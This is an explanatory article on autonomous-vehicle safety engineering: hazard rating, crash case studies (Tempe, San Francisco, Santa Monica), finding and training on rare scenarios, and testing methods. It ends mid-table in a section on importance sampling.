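The usual rating scheme comes from ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions, but a team can also apply it to errors such as misreading a sign. It gives each hazard three scores. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often the car is in situations where the failure would be dangerous, so a failure that matters only on ice scores low in Phoenix. Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and measures whether the people involved could still prevent the harm. A hazard scores C1 if at least 99% of drivers would prevent it, C2 if at least 90% would, and C3 if fewer would.

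The three scores combine into a level from A to D, which sets how rigorously the company must design and test the system. The standard uses a lookup table, but adding the scores gives the same answer. If no score is zero, a total of 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A lower total requires only ordinary quality control.

A car that fails to slow down for a queue at a red light could kill someone (S3), and queues turn up on nearly every drive (E4). With an attentive driver who can see the queue and brake, the hazard might score C1, for a total of 8 and level B. With the same fault, street and speed but no driver, it scores C3, and the total rises to 10 and level D, because neither the passenger nor remote assistance can replace the driver when the car has to brake within a second or two. The standard does count evasive action by people outside the car, such as a pedestrian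 jumping clear, but a team would be unwise to rely on it.

Almost every steering or braking hazard in a driverless car is therefore rated C3, so controllability no longer helps the team rank them. Exposure scores can also mislead, because engineers following ISO 26262 must ignore how many vehicles carry the system. Under the standard's guidance, E1, the lowest score above zero, applies to situations that most drivers meet less than once a year. A hazard in such a situation would reach only level A even if it could kill and nobody could prevent the harm, although a large fleet might meet that situation many times a week. It is better for an operator to judge severity separately first, then work out frequency from its fleet's mileage.

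### What half a second costs

A car at 30 mph travels 13.4 metres per second. If it brakes hard, at 7 m/s², its stopping distance is v²/2a, or 13.4²/14, about 12.8 m. If a person steps out 14 m ahead and the car brakes at once, it stops about a metre short of them.

Now suppose the software takes half a second longer to identify the person. The car travels 6.7 m at full speed in that time, which leaves 7.3 m for braking. It reaches the person at √(13.4² − 2 × 7 × 7.3) = 8.8 m/s, or about 20 mph.

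A half-second delay in braking does this much damage because braking removes the same amount of energy in every metre, and energy depends on the square of speed. A car braking from 30 mph is still doing 21 mph halfway through its braking distance. It loses most of its speed in the last few metres, so a car that brakes late can hit something before it reaches the part of its braking distance where it would have slowed the most.

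*A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024) gives formulas for calculating the risk of injury from impact speed. Monfort and Mueller analysed 202 recent US crashes in which the front of a vehicle hit someone aged 16 or over, and weighted the data because crash databases contain too many severe cases. The last two columns below apply their formulas to the average pedestrian and vehicle in the sample. "Serious" means level 3 or higher on the six-level scale that injury researchers use.

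| Delay before braking | Impact speed | Risk of serious injury or death | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No impact | – | – |
| 0.1 s | 4 mph | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.25 s | 12 mph | 7% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 s | 20 mph | 19% | 1% |
| 0.75 s | 25 mph | 33% | 3% |
| 1 s | 29 mph | 48% | 6% |

The risk of death climbs steeply at higher speeds. Monfort and Mueller estimate a risk of 10% at 31 mph, 25% at 37 mph, 50% at 42 mph and 75% at 48 mph.

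These figures also help a team score severity. ISO 26262's guidance suggests S2 when the chance of a serious injury exceeds 10%, and S3 when the chance of a critical or fatal injury exceeds 10%. By that rule, a delay of a quarter of a second leads to an S1 crash, half a second to an S2 crash, and a full second to a crash on the edge of S3. A team therefore can't score "brakes late for a pedestrian" without specifying how late and at what speed.

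Risk varies widely around these averages. For an 80-year-old hit at 20 mph, the same formulas give a 42% risk of serious injury, about twice the average. Vehicle height also matters, though mostly at higher speeds. At 35 mph, the risk of serious injury is 52% at the median car's bonnet height and 91% at the median pickup's. The curves also differ at low speeds. Tefft's *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death* (2013), which used US crashes from 1994 to 1998, gives a 10% risk of death at only 24 mph. An operator that uses the newer curve will estimate a lower risk of death in city-speed crashes, so it should at least check whether its conclusions hold under the older one.

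### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo SUV, was running Uber's experimental driving system with a safety operator at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents for the US government, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

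| Seconds before impact | What the software labelled her | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Along the next lane and nowhere, alternately |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
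| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere; partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The sensors detected her when the car was about 110 m away and travelling at 44 mph. Hard braking would have stopped it in 28 m. Even braking at 2 m/s², about as gently as for a traffic light, would have stopped it in just under 100 m.

The small error was that the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the object's label changed. Each time the woman's label changed, the software predicted her path from the new label alone. It predicted that a vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Her last few positions would have shown that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane, and the car could have braked for that without identifying her. The design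 also made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk, and the software never labelled her a pedestrian.

At 1.5 seconds before impact the car planned to steer around the pedestrian, but by 1.2 seconds it no longer could. It then held off braking for one second, as Uber's engineers had designed it to do whenever avoiding a crash needed braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than a set limit. They worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing. During that second the system checked the hazard without warning the operator. Afterwards it would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually. The car hit her at 39 mph.

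The harm grew at this point, with 1.2 seconds left and the car roughly 22 m away. Full braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. By Monfort and Mueller's formulas, that would have reduced the risk of death from about one in three to under 1%. Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up would have kept the impact above 30 mph, so that limit was harmful too. The rule treated all unavoidable crashes as equally bad. An engineer who had rated severity by impact speed would have seen that braking can still save a life when it is too late to avoid the crash.

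Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was off because Uber's system disabled it whenever the car drove itself. The companies said their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its system on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

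The other missing safeguard was the operator. She had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, with Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It also described such prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed that route 73 times with the car driving itself. Anyone who had scored the hazard C1 because a trained person sat behind the wheel would have overestimated how likely that person was to be watching the road.

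### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car hit her and then dragged her. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly over its disclosures about the crash, and Cruise then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate.

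The robotaxi's errors began before it touched the pedestrian. Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that the car had several possible ways to avoid the first impact. But its software couldn't recognise that a pedestrian in the next lane was about to be hit, and it lost track of her after the Nissan struck her.

After the robotaxi hit the woman, it could either make an emergency stop or pull over to the kerb. Exponent found three errors that led the car to keep moving, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's position wrong, so it didn't register that the car was already in the lane beside the kerb. The car dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 m) at 7.7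 mph. Her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera the whole time, but the software detected her legs only briefly and didn't classify or track them.

Pulling over is often the right thing to do. After a scrape along the door, for example, a car that stays in a live lane risks another crash. Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), citing the Quinn Emanuel report, notes that the Cruise car dragged the pedestrian during a manoeuvre designed to improve safety, the move to a minimal risk condition. The small error was misjudging the kind of collision, and the harm grew when the car set off again.

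Koopman suggests that after a crash with a pedestrian, the car should wait for a remote human to confirm before it moves, which would have prevented the dragging. Waiting unnecessarily would block a lane for a few minutes, whereas the car could drag someone if it moved when it should have waited. The software would have to be extremely reliable at telling these situations apart before it made sense to let the car decide alone.

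In both cities, the software had the vital information a few seconds earlier and then lost it. Uber's system discarded a pedestrian's path when it changed her label. According to Koopman, Cruise's system had registered that the car had probably run over a pedestrian, but no longer took this into account when it began to pull over.

The San Francisco crash also shows a gap in the risk curves. Monfort and Mueller's formulas give a risk of serious injury of only about 4% for a blow at 7.7 mph, but they don't account for a person being trapped under a moving car. A team that scores severity from the speed of the first impact will underrate any hazard in which the car causes further injury afterwards. The team should follow each scenario until the car is stationary and the injured person is clear of it.

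### Santa Monica, January 2026

On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the child got out of the last of five vehicles queued on the other side of the street and ran across the road from between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph when it braked, and it hit her with its front right corner and stopped almost immediately. She had minor injuries and did not need to go to hospital.

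According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car had slowed to under 6 mph by the time it touched her, while a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The human figure comes from Waymo's own model. If both brake at 7 m/s², that figure implies that the human driver starts braking about 0.3 seconds after the car does, which is believable.

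The biggest difference from San Francisco is that the car then stayed in its lane while a remote assistance worker in Michigan called 911, and the worker directed it to the kerb only afterwards.

The comparison with a human driver assumes, however, that the human would also have been doing 17 mph. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount in each metre. The Waymo slowed from 17 to 6 mph, which reduced the square of its speed by 253 (17² − 6²). At 15 mph the square is only 225, so a car braking equally hard from the same spot would have stopped before reaching her. The limit on that stretch of road was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 12 m back. Some drivers would have gone very slowly past a line of cars dropping off children, and others would have gone faster than the Waymo.

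Investigators are considering much the same question. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice that opened its investigation, covers whether the car was appropriately cautious given the school, the hour and the children nearby, as well as speed limits and what the car did after the impact. The NTSB had not determined a cause when it published its preliminary account in March, and its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* still listed the case as ongoing in April. A Reuters report in November, published by Claims Journal as *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), mentioned NHTSA's investigation without giving an outcome.

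So far, the evidence supports Waymo's account of how quickly the car reacted. It doesn't show whether the car should have been going more slowly, and a quick reaction can't always make up for driving too fast. If the child had run out a metre closer, the car would have hit her at about 10 mph.

### One error in every car

NHTSA's notice about Santa Monica concerns one car and one child, but covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles because they all ran the same generation of Waymo's driving system. Shared software makes failures cluster, even if it doesn't change their average number.

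Suppose 1,000 human drivers each have a 1% chance of misjudging a certain junction. About ten will get it wrong, and the number will rarely fall below 3 or rise above 20. Now suppose 1,000 robotaxis share one program, which has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that makes every car misjudge the junction. The average number of errors is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that no car gets it wrong and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. An operator could watch the cars perform perfectly for months and still not know whether the program has the flaw.

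Real fleets fall in between, because light, angle and timing vary even when the software doesn't. A shared flaw can therefore cause trouble only occasionally, which makes it harder to find. The other Volvos in Uber's fleet had the same software as the Tempe car, so any of them could have lost track of a pedestrian's path in the same way. But a change of label does harm only if the object is heading into the car's lane.

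Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how one fault can recur across a fleet. The school district in Austin recorded 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the road. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more, according to Claims Journal. NHTSA describes a common pattern in which the cars slow down or stop for a bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, then pass it anyway. Twenty-five violations by human drivers would probably have involved 25 different people, with different reasons. A similar cluster of errors occurred at construction sites. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026 after several had driven past ramp closures into roadworks (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

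Because the cars in a fleet share software, any of them may repeat another's error. A team should therefore score a near miss by the worst outcome that the same error could plausibly cause at any stop the fleet serves. If a car wrongly passes a school bus when no child is there, the team should score the error S3, even though it caused no harm and would be S0 if judged only by its outcome.

Some harms arise only when many cars fail together. One robotaxi stopped in a lane is a nuisance that drivers can usually get around, but if a shared fault or a lost network connection stops several hundred in the same minute, they can block enough streets to delay an ambulance. A team that rates hazards one car at a time will miss this risk.

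## Finding rare situations and training the car to handle them

Once a team knows which hazards matter most, it needs examples of them to train the car on, but most recordings don't help. Laura Major, who runs the robotaxi company Motional, said in early 2026 that less than 1% of the driving data its fleet collects is useful, according to Tech Brew.

The team therefore works in a loop. It finds an odd event in the recordings, searches for others like it, describes what the car should have done, generates variations of the event, retrains the software, and checks that nothing else has got worse.

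### Finding the scenes

Some unusual events are easy to find because they lead to hard braking or a request for remote assistance, which the car logs anyway. A car that confidently misreads a stop paddle doesn't brake hard or request assistance, so teams also use other AI models to search the footage.

Motional and researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, built a public dataset of rare driving scenes. They cut the company's logs into 30-second clips and had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rate the difficulty of each one from 1 to 10, using the front camera (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *nuReasoning*). Human experts reviewed the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed 82% of them as rare situations. The dataset contains 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each, or 105 hours out of 10,000, according to Kannan (2026), in *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning*.

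A clip qualified only if something unusual changed how the recorded vehicle drove, so a disco ball that nobody slowed down for would not count. This rule suits these logs, which Kannan describes as recordings of human drivers. In a robotaxi's own logs, it would exclude the worst failures, because a car that drives straight past a stop paddle shows no change in behaviour. A company searching its own fleet's logs also has to consider what a careful driver would have done.

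*Active Learning from Scene Embeddings for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes another method, which selects challenging scenes using the driving network's internal representation of each one. This avoids hand-written rules, but if the network represents a handheld stop paddle as an ordinary stop sign, the method will probably not select that scene.

After finding one failure, the team searches for more of the same kind. According to Intel, Mobileye could already search its footage in 2022 with plain-language phrases such as "tractor covered in snow". Its newer agent, Meteor, uses a more detailed index. A vision-language model (one that handles both images and text) writes about 120 words on each clip and scores it for visibility, rarity and complexity. The index also stores an embedding (a list of numbers that places similar scenes close together) for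 each clip, frame and object.

To test whether the driving software was failing to detect partly hidden people, as suspected, Meteor searched for phrases such as "feet hidden by car hood". According to Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, Meteor accepts such a theory only if the software does significantly worse on the retrieved clips than on average, because a single failure may come from one bad frame, and training on it would teach the car nothing useful.

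### Describing what the car should have done

A perception label such as "stop sign" isn't enough to determine how the car should respond to a paddle, so Huang and colleagues added three kinds of explanation to their clips. For a paddle, the spatial explanation might be that a worker is standing 14 metres ahead beside the only open lane. The decision explanation would be that the car stays stopped because the paddle reads STOP. The counterfactual explanation would be that pulling out is unsafe because oncoming traffic is using the lane.

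Gemini drafted these explanations and people checked them. Before corrections, the checkers agreed with 85% of the decision explanations but only 76% of the counterfactual ones. A team that skipped this check would train its car on many doubtful judgements about danger.

Explanations can also rely on events that hadn't happened yet. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which describes a driving model trained on 700,000 explained video segments, criticises earlier datasets for letting the labeller see the whole clip. The labeller might then write "slow down because a child is about to run out" when no child was visible yet. A model trained on such text learns to give reasons that aren't in its input. Huang and colleagues showed the labelling model what the driver did next but required it to find the reasons in the past and present frames.

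### Generating variations

If a search finds only a dozen paddles, the network may memorise them. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes a simulator called Genario that recreates a failure as synthetic video, then changes the weather, the light, and the shape and position of the obstacle. NVIDIA released a similar tool, OmniDreams, in June 2026.

If a variation changes the correct action, its label has to change too. Rotating the paddle by half a turn changes the correct action from waiting to driving on slowly, and a generator that smears the lettering produces a clip with no clear correct action. Generated scenes also vary only in ways that somebody thought of. Mobileye gives no figures for how much Genario's scenes improve its cars' driving.

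### Why more data helps so slowly

Next the team has to decide how much of the training mix should be rare scenes. *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) points out that replaying natural driving, training on a graded curriculum and training against adversarial scenes differ mainly in how they choose this mix. The simplest choice is to leave every scene at its natural frequency and collect more data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give two reasons why this works badly.

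Training normally minimises the average error, so a scenario with probability p contributes only about p to that average, even if the car fails every time. Suppose stop paddles appear in one scene in a million and the car always gets them wrong, while it gets 1% of ordinary scenes wrong. Lowering the error rate on ordinary scenes to 0.99% would reduce the average error 100 times as much as eliminating the paddle errors.

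The other reason is noise, because a recording shows only one action even in the many situations where several are safe. For example, one driver waits behind a parked van while another goes around it. Training on each recording shifts the network's weights towards that driver's choice, so the weights keep moving back and forth even after the network has learned the right probabilities. These shifts also disturb what it is learning about rare scenes.

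Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, analyze this for a simple network with one hidden layer and two possible answers. Nine-tenths of its examples are of one common type, whose recorded answer is equally likely to be either one. The rest are rare examples, each with a single fixed answer. The i-th most common rare example has a frequency proportional to 1/i^β, where a smaller β means a heavier tail. The network learns by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts its weights slightly after each example.

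After T steps, a rare example with probability p has appeared about pT times. Each appearance pushes the relevant weight in the same direction, so the signal is about pT. The common examples push that weight up or down at random. If the inputs have d dimensions, each random push has a size of about 1/√d in the direction that matters, and together they add up to about √(T/d), as in a random walk. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

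pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td)

The network can learn the example reliably only when this ratio reaches about 1, which takes around 1/(dp²) steps. With d = 1,000, learning an example that appears once in a million steps takes about a billion steps, during which the example appears about 1,000 times. An example ten times rarer takes 100 times as many steps.

Suppose the network has now learned every rare example down to rank i. The remaining error, ε, is the combined frequency of everything rarer, which is proportional to i^(1−β). The example at rank i has a frequency proportional to i^(−β), or equivalently to ε^(β/(β−1)). Putting that in place of p makes T proportional to 1/ε^(2β/(β−1)), so the error falls in proportion to

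T^(−(β−1)/(2β))

The table applies this formula to a ten-thousand-fold cut in error. For comparison, the last column gives the extra data needed if the network could learn each rare example perfectly from one appearance, as in the earlier estimates of how quickly a fleet meets new kinds of surprise.

| β | Exponent with noise | Extra data with noise | Extra data if one appearance is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
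| 1.25 | 0.10 | 10⁴⁰ times | 10²⁰ times |
| 1.5 | 0.17 | 10²⁴ times | 10¹² times |
| 2 | 0.25 | 10¹⁶ times | 10⁸ times |

No company could collect even 10⁸ times as much data as a large fleet already has. The plan would therefore fail even without the noise, though the noise makes it far worse.

### How far to trust the theorem

The appendix to the argument gives an order-of-magnitude derivation for one artificial network, under pessimistic assumptions. One is that the answers to the rare examples are independent, so learning one never helps with the next. But a real car that learns to stop for a person in a raincoat has probably learned something about a person in a Halloween costume.

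The noise may also fade during training. In the finished network that the appendix constructs, the hidden units for rare examples switch off when the input is a common example, so common examples don't change those units' weights. The derivation assumes that common examples keep changing these weights throughout training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deeper networks would do even worse.

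Nobody has measured β for city driving either. The value of 1.25 gives an exponent of 0.1, which the pair compare with the exponent from the Chinchilla study of language models. They put that exponent below 0.1, but the study fitted exponents of about 0.3, after subtracting the error that no amount of data removes.

In *Alpamayo-R1*, NVIDIA trained a small model on datasets of 100,000 to 2 million video segments and measured how far its predicted paths were from the driver's actual path. Twenty times as much data reduced the error by 14%, but nearly all of that gain came by 500,000 segments. Quadrupling the data from there reduced the error only from 0.880 to 0.874 metres. In a separate test, a model with 14 times as many parameters had an 11% lower error.

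These results are consistent with slow scaling, but they don't confirm the theorem. NVIDIA kept the number of training steps fixed, so the model saw each segment in the larger sets fewer times. Part of the remaining error also comes from drivers choosing between equally safe paths, which no model can predict. NVIDIA has kept scaling up anyway. In June, NVIDIA (2026) released Alpamayo 2 Super, which has 32 billion parameters. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* lists roughly 115,000 hours of training video for the model, up from 80,000 for *Alpamayo-R1*.

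### Training on the worst named scenario

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's remedy is to stop minimising the average over all driving. They build on boosting, an older method that repeatedly gives more weight to the examples a model gets wrong. Boosting handles mislabelled data badly, because a wrong label looks like a stubborn error and attracts more and more weight. Their version, scenario boosting, groups the examples into named scenarios and minimises

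max over s of the average error on G(s)

where s is a scenario such as "worker holding a stop paddle" and G(s) is a supply of varied examples of it. Meteor looks for the scenario with the highest average error, the driving software trains on it, and the process repeats.

Suppose the software gets 60% of paddle clips wrong but only 2% of clips showing a stop sign on a billboard. One of the billboard clips has the wrong label, so the software fails on it every time. Ordinary boosting would concentrate on that clip, while scenario boosting would concentrate on the paddles, because it averages over all the billboard clips and the bad label has little effect.

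The theorem also gives an idea of how much this could help, because the number of steps needed is proportional to 1/p². Raising the frequency of paddles from one in a million training examples to one in a hundred would cut the number of steps by a factor of 10⁸. But this works for any developer who finds enough varied examples of paddles, including one with an end-to-end system. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua accept that searching fleet data for rare events and simulating them both help for this reason, and that their analysis doesn't rule out end-to-end learning. The analysis is an argument against relying on more ordinary driving data.

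Taking the maximum also has drawbacks. The worst scenario may be one that no driver could handle, such as a child running out from behind a van in thick fog, and training on it could continue indefinitely without progress. The formula doesn't account for severity, so a team should multiply each scenario's error by the harm that error could cause. The formula also covers only scenarios that a person or an agent has already named.

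Scenario boosting describes Mobileye's own product, and the company hasn't published results showing that it makes cars drive better. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua have also held this general position since at least 2016, when *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* gave cases in which end-to-end training needs exponentially more examples than a system built from meaningful parts. Their argument may still be right, but an independent test would be stronger evidence than another derivation.

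### Do explanations improve driving?

NVIDIA and Motional are training models on written explanations of driving decisions as well as driving paths, aiming to learn more from each rare scene. These vision-language-action models take in camera images and produce both text and a driving path. Public datasets still rarely include such explanations. According to Huang and colleagues, Waymo's end-to-end dataset has 22.3 hours of driving in rare situations but no explanations, so a model can learn the drivers' actions from it but not their reasons.

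Researchers test such models in two ways. In an open-loop test, the model predicts a path from a recorded scene, and researchers compare that path with the recording. The model's predictions don't affect what happens next in the scene. In a closed-loop test, the model drives in a simulator, so if it drifts half a metre, it has to continue from there.

Lu, You and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest closed-loop comparison in *TacitVLA*, using 441 simulated scenes. They trained the same model without explanations, with explanations it wrote before choosing a path, and with explanations that did not directly influence the path. The table shows the third version's results alongside those from the other two papers.

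| Test | Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alpamayo-R1*, open loop, hard scenes | Distance from the driver's path, best of six tries | 0.994 m | 0.868 m |
| Huang and colleagues, open loop | Planning score out of 100 | 65.0 | 73.1 |
| *Alpamayo-R1*, closed loop, 75 scenes | Scenes in which the car left the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| *Alpamayo-R1*, closed loop, 75 scenes | Kilometres per at-fault event | 0.86 ± 0.11 | 0.87 ± 0.18 |
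| Lu and colleagues, closed loop | Overall scene score | 46.4% | 52.5% |
| Lu and colleagues, closed loop | Scenes with an at-fault collision | 6.9% ± 1.6 | 6.7% ± 0.3 |

The open-loop gains are clear, but they partly reflect closer imitation of human drivers. In Huang and colleagues' score, resemblance to the human driver, which has the most weight after collisions and leaving the road, rose from 55 to 62. The share of predicted paths without an at-fault collision rose only from 94.9% to 96.3%. NVIDIA's 12% improvement counts the best of six predicted paths, but a car can drive only one.

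In closed loop, explanations helped the cars stay on the road in NVIDIA's test and complete more scenes in Lu and colleagues' test, but neither result in the table shows a clear reduction in at-fault collisions. The model that wrote its explanations first had fewer at-fault collisions (5.5%), but the difference is about the size of the variation between runs. *Alpamayo-R1* also reports a 25% reduction in close encounters, but this was a drop from 4% to 3% of 75 scenes, a difference of less than one scene. Small tests are generally unreliable for measuring rare events. *RoCA* (2025) omits collision rates for rare manoeuvres because it had too few samples.

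NVIDIA also drove *Alpamayo-R1* on city streets without human intervention. The paper gives no mileage for these drives, so they show that the model can run in a car but provide little evidence about its safety.

The benefit seems to come from learning to write explanations, since writing them during the drive adds little. Lu and colleagues' models scored almost the same whether or not the path depended on the text, and skipping the text cut the delay from 269 to 127 milliseconds. When Huang and colleagues had a model write before it planned, it took 1.7 seconds instead of 0.2 and scored slightly lower. A car at 30 mph travels about 20 metres in those extra 1.5 seconds.

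### When the words and the driving disagree

A driving model's written explanation may not show why the car made a mistake, because the text often doesn't match the path the model produces. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) compared the steering and speed changes in each model's text with those in its path. They used the test portion of their dataset of 1,000 unusual scenes, which include roadworks, accidents and bad weather. In 50% to 97% of scenes, depending on the model, the steering, speed or both didn't match.

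Eight of the ten models scored higher when the researchers carried out their written actions with a simple model of how a car moves than when they drove the paths they had produced themselves. The exceptions were NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, which planned best. Alpamayo 2's path fully matched its text in only 14% of scenes, and its score changed from 5.06 to 5.10 out of 10 when the researchers hid the text from the part that produces the path. Even when they made the text nonsensical, the Alpamayo models' paths stayed largely sensible.

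Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models handle rare scenes better than other models, but reasoning may not be the cause, because the models also differ in size and training data. One reasoning model, AutoVLA, scored below two of the three models without reasoning. The tests were also open-loop, though the scoring accepts several reasonable manoeuvres and correlates moderately with closed-loop results.

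A car could generate the text "wait for the worker to turn the paddle" and pull out anyway. The text may help a team investigating the failure find similar clips, but correcting it won't necessarily correct the driving.

### Can retraining remove a bad habit?

Koopman warns that training on an edge case may not fix it, and cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses. He suspects that end-to-end learning is the cause, because it can be hard to work out which training data would change a bad behaviour, but he says this is speculation.

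Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua note that a network may learn whether to stop or go from what surrounding drivers do. Most clips of a traffic paddle show a queue, so a car that copies the vehicle ahead stops and goes correctly without using the paddle. Adding 10,000 more such clips would reinforce the same shortcut. The team needs clips in which the shortcut fails, such as a STOP paddle with no car ahead, but it has to suspect the shortcut before it can search for them.

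*Alpamayo-R1* reports both gains and losses from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and receives a reward for good ones. When NVIDIA rewarded only good explanations, their grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the model's paths moved further from the driver's and matched the explanations less often. When NVIDIA also rewarded paths that matched the explanations, the share that did rose to 85%, from 62% before reinforcement learning. Adding a reward for safety then reduced close encounters to 3.7%, from 6.9% at the start. The earlier model also tended to stop halfway through a stop-sign junction and never move off, while the retrained one completed the manoeuvre in NVIDIA's example.

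Retraining can change an end-to-end model's driving, at least when the reward depends directly on the driving. NVIDIA's newer AlpaGym extends this by training models in simulation on the consequences of their decisions. But these results are averages from a research model, and none shows that a company can reliably remove one habit from a deployed car. Koopman's claim is reasonable as a warning, though nobody has shown that end-to-end systems are worse in this respect than modular ones.

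A team can test its fix on clips of the failure that were kept out of training, preferably from another city. If the car would still fail 1% of the time, it has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent clips. Three hundred generated versions of one crossing guard's stop paddle don't count as independent. The test set also needs opposite cases, such as a guard with a lowered paddle, because a car that stops for every paddle would pass a test without them.

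The team then has to rerun its tests on everything else. Huang and colleagues' model, trained on rare scenes, scored 72.7 on a separate benchmark called NAVSIM, compared with 82.0 for a model trained on NAVSIM's own data. Differences in sensors may explain part of the gap, but the result is a reason to keep ordinary driving in the training data. Even a slight decline in ordinary driving can matter. Suppose retraining removes a paddle error that occurred once every million miles but makes the car brake hard for no reason once every 10,000 miles. Each week, a fleet driving 4 million miles would avoid four paddle errors but make 400 needless hard stops, some of them with another car close behind.

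## Testing rare situations before they happen on the road

After retraining, the team has to check whether the car now handles the rare scenes, and it can't wait for them to occur on the road. The team can test with recordings, in simulation, on a closed track, or on public roads with a test driver at the wheel.

### Where to run the test

Suppose a team has retrained its car's software to recognize road workers' stop paddles. The cheapest test is to run the new software on a recording of such a scene. The recording contains real sensor data, including glare, so it is a good check of whether the software now recognizes the paddle. But the test is open-loop, meaning that the software's decisions don't change the recording. If the new software pulls out where the recorded car waited, the recording has no camera images from the car's new position.

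In a closed-loop simulator, the car can leave the path the original car drove, but the simulator tests only the parts of the car's software that it runs. Some simulators skip the sensors and give the planner a finished list of objects. If that list includes "worker, paddle showing STOP", the car can't misread the paddle, so it may pass the test however bad its perception is.

Tests on a closed track use real brakes, tyres, sensors and other equipment. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo stages near-collisions. Staff rehearse with one vehicle moving at a time, mark a line that the other participants should not cross, and use mannequins when a person would be in danger. Some scenes are still too fast to stage, and others need something the track lacks, such as a light rail crossing. Waymo often records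 a safe version on the track, then changes the other vehicle's speed or position in simulation until the encounter becomes dangerous.

Supervised driving on public roads exposes the car to situations nobody thought of, but any particular rare one will probably not occur. The test driver also takes over when a scene looks dangerous, so nobody sees what the car would have done. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues addressed this in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) by simulating each event as if the driver had not taken over. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) reports that Waymo's cars drove over 6.1 million miles in 2019 and had 18 actual contacts. The simulations predicted another 29, more than half of the total.

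### Making a one-in-a-million event common

If a simulator copies ordinary traffic faithfully, dangerous events are as rare in it as they are on the street. Importance sampling makes these events more common in the simulation, then corrects the results to account for their increased frequency.

Let x stand for everything that happens on one simulated trip. Its probability in real traffic is p(x), and its probability in the altered simulator is q(x). C(x) is 1 if the trip ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The real crash probability is

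P = Σ p(x) C(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × C(x)

The team can estimate the second sum by running trips in the altered simulator, multiplying each crash by the weight p(x)/q(x), and averaging over all the trips. This estimate is right on average as long as every trip that could end in a crash has some chance of appearing in the altered simulator.

Suppose another driver runs a red light across the car's path on one trip in a million, and the car crashes on 20% of those trips. Assume for now that it never crashes on other trips. The team changes the simulator so that half of all trips include a red-light runner.

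| | Ordinary simulation | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
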